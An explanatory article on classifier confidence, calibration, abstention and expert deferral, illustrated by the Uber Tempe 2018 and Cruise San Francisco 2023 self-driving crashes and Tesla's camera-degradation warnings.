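# Confident errors in high-stakes classifiers: self-driving perception, loan decisions, and whether abstention and expert deferral make them safer

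## What a classifier's confidence is, and how a system can decline to decide

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Self-driving cars use classifiers to label what their cameras and other sensors detect as pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles or other objects. Lenders use them to sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Developers build most modern classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers for many past examples. The developers then rely on the program to classify new cases correctly too.

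A confident error is a wrong prediction whose confidence score (a number meant to rank or measure how likely the prediction is to be correct) is high enough for the system to act on it. For example, a self-driving car may keep its speed when it should brake, or a lender may reject someone who would have repaid. Engineers have two main remedies. Under selective prediction, or abstention, the classifier answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold. Under deferral, the system passes the case to a human or another expert, who then decides or advises. Both remedies depend on wrong predictions getting low scores. Developers can check this on the data they have, but it is much harder to establish that it will hold on a road or in an economy unlike those data.

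### From scores to a label

Most perception systems use neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic and end with one raw score for each category. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. Raw scores of 0 for "pedestrian" and 2.2 for "not a pedestrian" become 0.10 and 0.90. The last step outputs only the category with the largest number. This output is called a hard label, and it doesn't include how likely the category is to be right.

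The softmax numbers sum to one for every input, which makes them look like probabilities even when the input fits none of the network's categories. If a network whose only categories are "cat" and "dog" is given a photograph of a bicycle, its two outputs will still add up to 100%.

The step from score to label is easy to overlook because software does it by default. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, divides classification into a statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). In scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, an example model gives two cases a 94% probability of belonging to class 0 and two others a 96% probability of belonging to class 1. The standard command returns only the labels 0, 0, 1, 1. With two classes the built-in cut-off is 50%, so a case at 51%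 would get the same label as a case at 96%. The same page describes such fixed cut-offs as "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". In its insurance example, the cut-off that best served the business was about 2%.

### Calibration

A score of 90% is useful as a probability only if predictions with that score are right about 90% of the time. A classifier whose scores meet this condition is calibrated. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of developing lung cancer within six years of a scan. Among patients given a risk of 0.7, 70% should develop it. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by score, compare the average score in each group with the share that turned out correct, and average the gaps.

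Calibration is measured over a group of predictions, so a classifier can be well calibrated on average but overconfident in some conditions. For example, a detector's predictions at 80% confidence might be right 95% of the time by day and 50% of the time at night. If two thirds of those predictions were made by day, the overall accuracy would be exactly 80%, and the detector would look well calibrated despite being overconfident at night. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) makes the same point about diagnosis, where a patient wants to know how reliable the test is in her own case.

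Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. A model that is wrong 6% of the time could report 94% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help find the errors. Picking out doubtful cases requires lower scores for likely errors, which a model can have without being calibrated. Weighing the consequences of a decision requires scores that are calibrated as well.

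### Noise and ignorance

A score of 50% can reflect either randomness or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would resolve only the doubt about the word (it means "head"). Researchers call uncertainty from randomness or noise in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Similarly, one weather forecaster may have solid grounds for putting the chance of rain at 50%, while another says 20% based on so little data that the figure is itself a guess. A single softmax output does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

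The difference may not matter for a system that must answer at once. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, it matters when the system can refuse or delay, because the useful next step depends on where the doubt comes from. If a model was trained on few pictures of wheelchairs, more pictures will help, and so will a person who recognises a wheelchair. If the image is a grey blur, a person may do no better, and the car needs a different sensor or to get a few metres closer.

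That last example also shows why the boundary is blurry. Noise that looks irreducible can disappear with a new measurement, because two groups of cases that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, acknowledges that extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Others question the division itself. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in it and proposes a replacement. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), critics object that the two terms are used for at least four things: how uncertain a prediction is, how far more data would reduce that uncertainty, how well the model performs, and how scattered the data are. Defenders reply that "reducible" always means reducible within a stated setup, so the same uncertainty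 can count as aleatoric for a team that can only collect more images and epistemic for a team that can add a radar.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) challenges the usual textbook definition by proving that some uncertainty that isn't due to noise cannot be removed by any amount of further data from the conditions of use, even though one observation of another kind removes it entirely. For example, a lender may need a fact that the application form doesn't cover. A million more completed forms would not supply it, but one bank statement may. So collecting more data does not always resolve a model's uncertainty, and a fallback (whatever a system does when it does not act on its own prediction) helps most when it brings in information that the model lacked.

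### What a bare label costs

Suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as harmful as braking for nothing. Let the harm of needless braking be 1, and let p be the probability that the object ahead is a pedestrian. The average harm is then 1,000p from driving on and 1 − p from braking. Braking is less harmful on average when 1,000p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/1,001 (about 0.1%).

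Suppose a classifier puts p, the probability of a pedestrian, at 10%. It outputs "not a pedestrian" because that is the likelier answer, and if the score is calibrated, the label will be correct nine times in ten. Acting on it is still a bad decision, because driving on has an expected loss of 100, more than a hundred times the expected loss of 0.9 from braking. The 1,000-to-1 ratio of losses is a standard teaching device; Zhe's university lecture *Bayesian Decision Theory* (2019) applies it to a missed cancer and a false alarm.

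Lending works the same way, with smaller numbers. If a lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, lending is profitable on average only when the probability of default is below 500/5,500, or about 9%. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome labels an applicant with a 30% chance of default "will repay", and a lender who acts on that label loses $1,150 on average. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient whose true risk of cancer is 30%. The prediction that she will not develop it is probably correct, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might choose a very different plan of care.

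A label is enough for a single decision if the harm from each kind of error is fixed and the developers have set the cut-off at 0.1%. But the harm varies with the situation. With a lorry close behind on a wet road, the harm from needless hard braking might be 50 instead of 1, which raises the break-even probability to about 5%. A planner can adjust for this only if it receives the probability, because a label already has the developers' assumptions about harm built into it.

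The loss grows when several components work in sequence. Suppose that, before any sensor reading, there is a 5% chance of a pedestrian in a given spot. The camera's classifier raises this to 30%, and so does the radar's. If the two make their errors independently, the combined probability is about 78%, because each has found evidence that the other did not use. But if each classifier passes on only its more likely label, the next component receives "not a pedestrian" twice. It then has no basis for slowing a little or waiting for another frame, because its input is the same as it would be for an empty spot.

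A bank with 10,000 decisions and enough staff to review 500 of them would like to review the 500 most likely to be wrong. If the classifier gives a confidence score with each decision, the bank can sort by score and review the least confident first. If it gives only labels, the bank has to choose at random, and if 6% of the decisions are wrong, a random 500 will contain about 30 of the 600 errors.

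A classifier's errors do more harm because they repeat. A trained classifier is normally deterministic, so the same input gives the same output, and similar inputs usually give similar outputs. Two tired drivers tend to make different mistakes at different moments, but ten thousand cars with the same software will all misread the same unusual trailer, and running a second copy as a check adds nothing. The copies also share the same confidence score, so the score alone does not stop the repetition, but a low score would at least let the operator find such cases across the fleet before one of them causes harm.

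### When a score is worse than none

All of this assumes that the score is roughly right, and it may not be. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* notes that a model may be entirely certain about a wrong prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that the network EfficientNet misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

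A wrong confidence score can do more harm than no score. Suppose the true chance of a pedestrian is 10% and the classifier reports 0.05%. The cost calculation above would then favour driving on, and that decision would seem more rigorous than one based on a bare label. A car with no score might follow a cruder rule, such as slowing for any object in its lane, and that rule would have worked. Similarly, if a bank's staff review only low-confidence decisions, they never see the classifier's confident errors. To address this problem, Fisch and colleagues built a system in which a second network estimates whether the first network's confidence is trustworthy and withholds that confidence when it is not, "rather than risk misleading a user".

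Confidence scores can also be too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that many recent image models tend to be underconfident, whereas older networks were typically overconfident. Underconfidence is safer for pedestrians, but it causes needless braking and reviews, and developers cannot assume which way a new model will lean. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), shows that an operator can also deliberately lower a model's confidence for chosen groups while its overall performance stays strong. A lender could then refuse service to those groups and claim to be acting out of caution.

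A calibrated score is better than a label alone, because anyone who wants the label can still derive it from the score. But a score that nobody has tested under the conditions of use may be worse than a label assigned by a cautious rule.

### Chow's rule

A selective classifier consists of a model, a function that gives each prediction a confidence score, and a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system gives the model's answer, and otherwise it abstains. The simplest score is the largest softmax output. Another common method is to train several networks from different starting points and average their outputs, so that disagreement among them lowers the score.

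In the early decades of pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold by comparing the penalties for answering and abstaining. Let a correct answer have a penalty of 0, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention c, and let p now stand for the probability that the model's top answer is correct. The average penalty is 1 − p for answering and c for abstaining. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when p is greater than 1 − c, and abstain otherwise. If a human review is a fifth as bad as an error, c is 0.2 and the model should answer only when p is above 80%. With two categories, p is always at least 50%, so abstaining never lowers the average penalty when c is 0.5 or more.

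To apply the rule, the system only has to determine which side of the threshold each case falls on, not the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since the model answers in both cases.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows that if a classifier's scores are true probabilities, one can calculate its error rate from its rejection rate alone, without checking any answers. Cases scored at 85% are then wrong 15% of the time and cases scored at 95% are wrong 5% of the time, so counting the cases at each level gives the total number of errors. In practice, estimated probabilities always contain errors, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best tradeoff.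 The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports better results this way on satellite-type images from several sensors.

The simple rule also treats all errors as equally costly, which is a problem in the pedestrian example. At a 10% chance of a pedestrian, the label "not a pedestrian" has 90% confidence, so a selective classifier with a threshold of 80% will accept it and the car will drive on. Abstention helps here only if the rule accounts for the unequal costs. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) sets out the general version of the rule, which compares the cost of abstaining with the expected cost of the best available answer. Suppose the car can abstain by easing off the accelerator, which costs 0.2 and leaves time to stop if the object proves to be a person. Driving on is then best only when the chance of a pedestrian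 is below 0.02%, and full braking only when it is above 80%. Easing off is best everywhere in between, a wide range that is not centred on 50%.

### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if higher-confidence answers are more often correct, also lowers selective risk.

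In an invented example, a model classifies 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong, an error rate of 6%. Its operators then have it abstain on the 100 cases with the lowest confidence, which include 40 of the 60 errors. The model now answers 900 cases, a coverage of 90%, and gets 20 wrong, so its selective risk is 20/900, or 2.2%.

| | Cases answered | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
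| No abstention | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Abstain on 100 at random | 900 | about 54 | about 6% |
| Abstain on the 100 least confident | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Abstain on 100 with perfect ranking | 900 | 0 | 0% |

The random row shows that declining randomly chosen cases does not lower the error rate on the rest, so the whole gain comes from the ranking. The last row shows perfect ranking, where every error falls among the 100 cases the system declines and the other 900 answers are all correct. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure real systems against this ideal in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They trace the shortfall to several sources, including noise that no model could remove, a model too weak for the task, and scores that put cases in the wrong order.

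Recalibrating scores with the same increasing formula, for instance by shrinking them all towards the middle, leaves their order unchanged. The 100 least confident cases are therefore the same 100 as before, and the same 20 errors get through. Developers often try to improve abstention this way, but Rabanser and Papernot found that better selection needs methods that can reorder the cases, such as corrections that draw on richer features of the input. Recalibration still helps anyone who sets the threshold by Chow's rule, because that rule depends on the scores' actual values.

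Abstention also has a drawback that selective risk leaves out. The model was right on 60 of the 100 cases set aside. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and an abstention as a loss of c, the total loss goes from 60 to 20 + 100c, so abstaining reduces it only when c is less than 0.4. The 20 errors that remain are the confident ones, so the system acts on them instead of abstaining.

### Handing the case on, and data that change

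What happens to the 100 cases depends on the fallback. Rabanser describes the fallbacks people usually hope for: a car in dense fog slows or stops, a diagnostic model sends an unclear tumour to a radiologist, and a lender's model leaves a borderline application to an analyst. Deferring is easier for the lender than for the car, because an applicant can wait a day, while a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres every second it waits for an answer. Stopping in a live traffic lane is also dangerous.

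Deferral is abstention in which a human or another expert takes the case, so its value depends on that expert. If reviewers get 15 of the 100 cases wrong, the whole system makes 35 errors in 1,000, or 3.5%. If they get 40 wrong, it makes 60, as many as the model did alone, even though the selective risk is still 2.2%. The reviewers' usual accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases, which are not their usual ones and may well be hard for people too. For this reason, learning to defer uses the errors of both the model and the expert to train the rule that decides who handles each case.

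Every figure so far also depends on future cases resembling past ones, because the threshold is set from past data. In the ordinary procedure, which Liang and colleagues describe, developers take a trained model and a small set of cases with known answers, compute the score and error for each case, choose the threshold that meets the target for coverage or risk, and put the system into use. Even if future cases do resemble past ones, chance leaves some uncertainty about the risk at that threshold. With 20 errors in 900 answers, the true selective risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.2%.

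A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct answer does not. For example, snow may cover the road, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". Liang and colleagues also consider inputs whose true category is not one the model can choose. Any answer the model gives is then wrong, so abstention is the only good outcome. The relation between input and correct answer can also change, as when a recession causes applicants who would once have repaid to default.

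After a shift, a model's confidence often falls too little to match its drop in accuracy, because a network can give high scores to inputs quite unlike its training data. The model then abstains too rarely to prevent the extra errors. Suppose that in the following month the same model, with the same threshold, again abstains on 100 cases in 1,000 but gets 70 of the other 900 wrong. Its selective risk is now 7.8%, higher than the 6% it had in the first month with no abstention at all. Coverage is still 90%, so the operators will see no difference until someone checks the answers.

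## Two crashes in which a car acted on a wrong label: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

The records of two self-driving car crashes are detailed enough to follow the software's labels almost second by second. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman whom its software never labelled as a pedestrian. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman. Its software labelled the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her along the road while pulling over. Both cars acted on wrong labels, so the mistakes had the effect of confident errors. The published timelines list the labels and the cars' actions but no confidence scores, so how much doubt the software could have registered can only be inferred.

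### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with added cameras, radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018 it was driving itself at about 45 mph along a dry, lit road, while one employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her from then on, but its label for her kept changing.

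| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
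| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how these label changes disrupted the software's predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, or tracking history, and from a goal that came with its label. An object in a traffic lane labelled "vehicle", for example, got the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It then had only one position to work from, which wasn't enough to show the object's direction of travel, even though it had been measuring the object for seconds.

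Even a correct label might not have prevented the crash. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept labeling them a pedestrian. Uber's staff knew that people crossed mid-block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported meeting such pedestrians, and operator training covered them.

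One and a half seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object at the edge of the car's lane that it had classified as stationary. Three tenths of a second later, it relabeled the object as a bicycle directly in the car's path. The car no longer had room to steer around it, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

### A second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it held back the planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The company told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.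 The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there after the one-second delay and braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked. If braking within those limits could not prevent it, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late for any driver to prevent the collision. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

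The worry about false alarms had some basis. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking, but a car that often brakes hard for nothing will get hit from behind more often. The delay is harder to defend because the car didn't alert the operator when it began, even though the delay was partly meant to give the operator time to step in.

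The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a physical test gave similar results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove an ordinary XC90 of the same year at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

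### The supervisor as fallback

The car's own braking was held back and the Volvo system was off, so the only remaining fallback was the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency faulted Uber for not managing the risk that its software would misclassify people, but it made no finding about uncertainty or confidence scores. Any account of the crash in those terms is therefore an interpretation of the NTSB's facts.

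The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to stop.

The Tempe operator's inattention was partly a known effect of the job. In automation complacency, people monitor an automated system less closely, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers have found this in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial plants. The NTSB had already investigated a passenger ship's grounding and two crashes of partly automated cars in which people relied too heavily on automation. In general, the less often a system fails, the worse its supervisors are at catching the failures. The operator had completed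 the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

An estimate of the value of deferral that treats the expert's error rate as fixed will be too optimistic if improvements to the model make the expert less watchful. Uber had also weakened its human oversight. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It also rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, even though such reviews had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year.

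### How much room the car had

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 44.8 mph (20 metres per second) and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point where it would hit the woman. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so at the software's deceleration limit of 7 m/s² the car needed 20² / 14, or about 29 metres, to stop. It therefore had about 45 metres in which to start braking, which it covered in a little over two seconds.

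This leaves out the time the brakes take to build up. At Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres. To stop the car within its own limits, the software would have had to start braking about 2.3 seconds before impact. It registered the emergency about 1.1 seconds after that point.

The recorded speeds also allow a rough estimate of the effect of the one-second suppression. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Braking immediately, within the limits then in force, would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the braking force would barely have had time to build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. A slower approach would also have given the woman longer to get clear, which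 is how the Volvo system avoided most of its simulated collisions. Braking earlier would have helped more, because the car still had room to stop in the seconds when the software predicted no conflict.

At 3.9 seconds the car didn't need an emergency stop. Braking at 3 m/s², less than half the emergency limit, would have stopped it in about 73 metres, including the build-up. Action suppression applied only to harder braking, so it would not have activated.

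### Passing uncertainty through the pipeline

The year before the crash, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2017) had described this kind of failure in general terms. Driving software at the time usually worked as a pipeline: perception labelled the objects, prediction estimated where they would go, and planning chose the car's movements. The paper warned that an early mistake would carry through the pipeline if each stage passed on only its best answer. It cited the first death in a car with an assisted-driving system, in which perception had mistaken the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

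They proposed that every stage should accept and produce probabilities, and that the software should make a hard decision only at the end, when it had to steer or brake. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the self-driving car's path. The perception stage detects the car but misses its indicator and the fact that it is in the turning lane. With only hard labels, the prediction stage has no basis for predicting a turn, but with probabilities it can calculate the chance of one, and the planning stage can slow the self-driving car.

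In Tempe, a planner of this kind could have considered several explanations of the same object at once: a vehicle in the next lane, something stationary, or a person or cyclist crossing. Suppose it initially gave the crossing explanation a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The object was moving sideways, from the turn lanes into the left lane and then towards the car's own lane. If each new position was three times as likely for something crossing as for the alternatives, and the measurements were independent, three measurements would have multiplied the odds by 27, bringing them to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that the object was crossing. Because hitting a person is so much worse than braking unnecessarily, the planner would have had reason to slow down well before that point. Uber's software could not accumulate evidence in this way because it started over each time the label changed.

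The flickering labels were a warning, because a classifier that changes its answer several times in about a second is uncertain, whatever its scores. A simple count of the changes would have measured that uncertainty.

There are good reasons not to put too much weight on this account. A planner can only use the explanations its designers have given it, and Uber's designers had left out the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Labels may also change often on harmless objects, and a car that slowed every time could itself be a hazard. The software already generated several possible paths for each object, although it based them all on the object's current label. Simpler measures, such as keeping the tracking history or leaving the Volvo system on, might well have prevented this crash.

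McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on feeding uncertain inputs into scene prediction, and doing so fast enough for a moving car looked extremely difficult. The approximations available for neural networks could also understate the uncertainty. Their paper no longer describes current driving software. Prediction programs now commonly give several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each. Developers also train perception, prediction and planning together more often, so the stages exchange richer numerical information than a single label. The newer designs can still make confident errors in unfamiliar scenes.

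### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. By then it had made most of the simpler repairs. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross mid-block. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on.

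Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber was testing its own fix on the one crash it was meant to address, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual scenes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but that evidence comes from driving at 25 mph or less, where there is more time to check a hazard than at the 45 mph of the Tempe tests.

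The company put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also set up a separate safety department. These changes address complacency because the company no longer relies on one person to stay alert unaided.

### San Francisco: braking for an object without a label

On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She cleared the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the taxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and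 a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The taxi's software labelled and tracked the woman correctly as she crossed. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it last labelled her a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the taxi struck her. The taxi still braked, because its sensors detected "occupied space" ahead and the software treated unlabelled obstacles as possible people, a more cautious default than Uber's treatment of "other" objects. But the taxi braked too late to help much, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

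Cruise described the collision as unavoidable. Koopman disputes this, citing Exponent's own finding that braking at the moment she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided any contact. He also objects to the taxi's earlier acceleration. While she was still walking across its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but speeding up left the taxi with less time to react when something happened that the model had not predicted.

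### A fallback chosen by a wrong label

The taxi's software had a separate component to detect collisions and choose how to respond. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the response depended on factors such as who was involved, how severe the impact seemed and which part of the car had been hit. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

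This time the component labelled the collision a side impact. According to a passage of Exponent's analysis reprinted by the car news site The Autopian (2024), most of the woman's body was hidden from the lidar just before impact. The sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact. It stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her body underneath, and began to move again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

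A mapping error also contributed. The taxi was already in the lane nearest the kerb, but the software did not register this, so the car drove on to reach that lane. It could have gone on for as much as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel, turning against the woman's leg, was moving at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic program wrongly reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. This wrong label happened to limit her injuries.

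Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a scraped door but a dangerous one if a person is under the car. The fallback's safety therefore depended on a classifier that had to work just after a collision, when its view was worst. A rule to abstain whenever confidence is low would not have solved this by itself, because the system would still have had to choose what to do when it abstained. The safer approach is to choose the fallback whose harm is acceptable under every explanation that remains plausible. Here that meant staying put, which would have blocked a lane for a few minutes if the "side impact" label had been right and would have avoided the severe injuries that moving caused when it was wrong.

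The available evidence gave reason to doubt the label. The software had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away, and the car had then hit something that the software treated as possibly a person. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. According to Carrier Management, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". Exponent's published findings concern wrong classification and lost tracking. The claim that a measure of uncertainty would have kept the taxi still is an inference beyond those findings, and it would be wrong if the component had been highly confident in its label.

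Staying put is also risky. A car stopped in a lane at night can get hit from behind, and Cruise's stranded taxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged a design that moved out of the lane quickly. But these risks grow the longer a car stays stopped, and the taxi waited only a twentieth of a second.

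*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (Koopman, 2024) argues that waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move could have avoided the dragging entirely. Cruise could have done this because staff at a remote centre in Arizona were connected to the taxi's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, though by then the taxi was already pulling over. One of them recalled seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, so they would probably have kept the car where it was. However, Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, and Cruise first rated the crash a "minor collision" based on the remote centre's description.

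### The recall and the end of Cruise

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. It said the updated collision component would have kept the taxi stationary on 2 October, and estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its chief executive had called the crash an "edge case" when he decided not to ground the fleet immediately.

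That rarity makes confidence scores very hard to check. Collecting 100 real examples of such collisions to test the scores would take between 1 billion and 10 billion miles of driving. Cruise relied on simulation and a search of past driving data, which can test the situations that engineers think of. For situations they don't think of, a cautious rule such as "after hitting an unidentified object, do not move until a person has looked" has the advantage of not needing calibration.

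The company also created a chief safety officer post, and its chief executive and several other leaders left. Its handling of the aftermath hurt the company at least as much as the crash did. In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise did not point out that the taxi had dragged the woman, although more than 100 employees knew by then, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) traces General Motors' decision to shut Cruise down back to that suspension.

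The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and avoiding action by the vehicle in all five. By then no version of Cruise's software was running on public roads. The company had installed the new collision component in its supervised test cars, but its driverless service never resumed, so the repair was never tested in that service.

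## Tesla's warning system for impaired cameras

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. It relies entirely on cameras, so low sun, fog or dust can remove much of the information it needs. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when conditions had impaired the cameras and warn the driver in time to take over. This degradation detection system is a large-scale attempt to make a perception system detect its own limits. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating since 2024 whether it succeeds.

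The system combines abstention with deferral, but it evaluates the whole view instead of individual labels. This matters because a classifier gives confidence scores only to objects it has detected. If haze hides a lorry completely, the software produces no label for it, and so no score that could fall below a threshold. The system therefore needs a separate check for images that are too poor to rely on.

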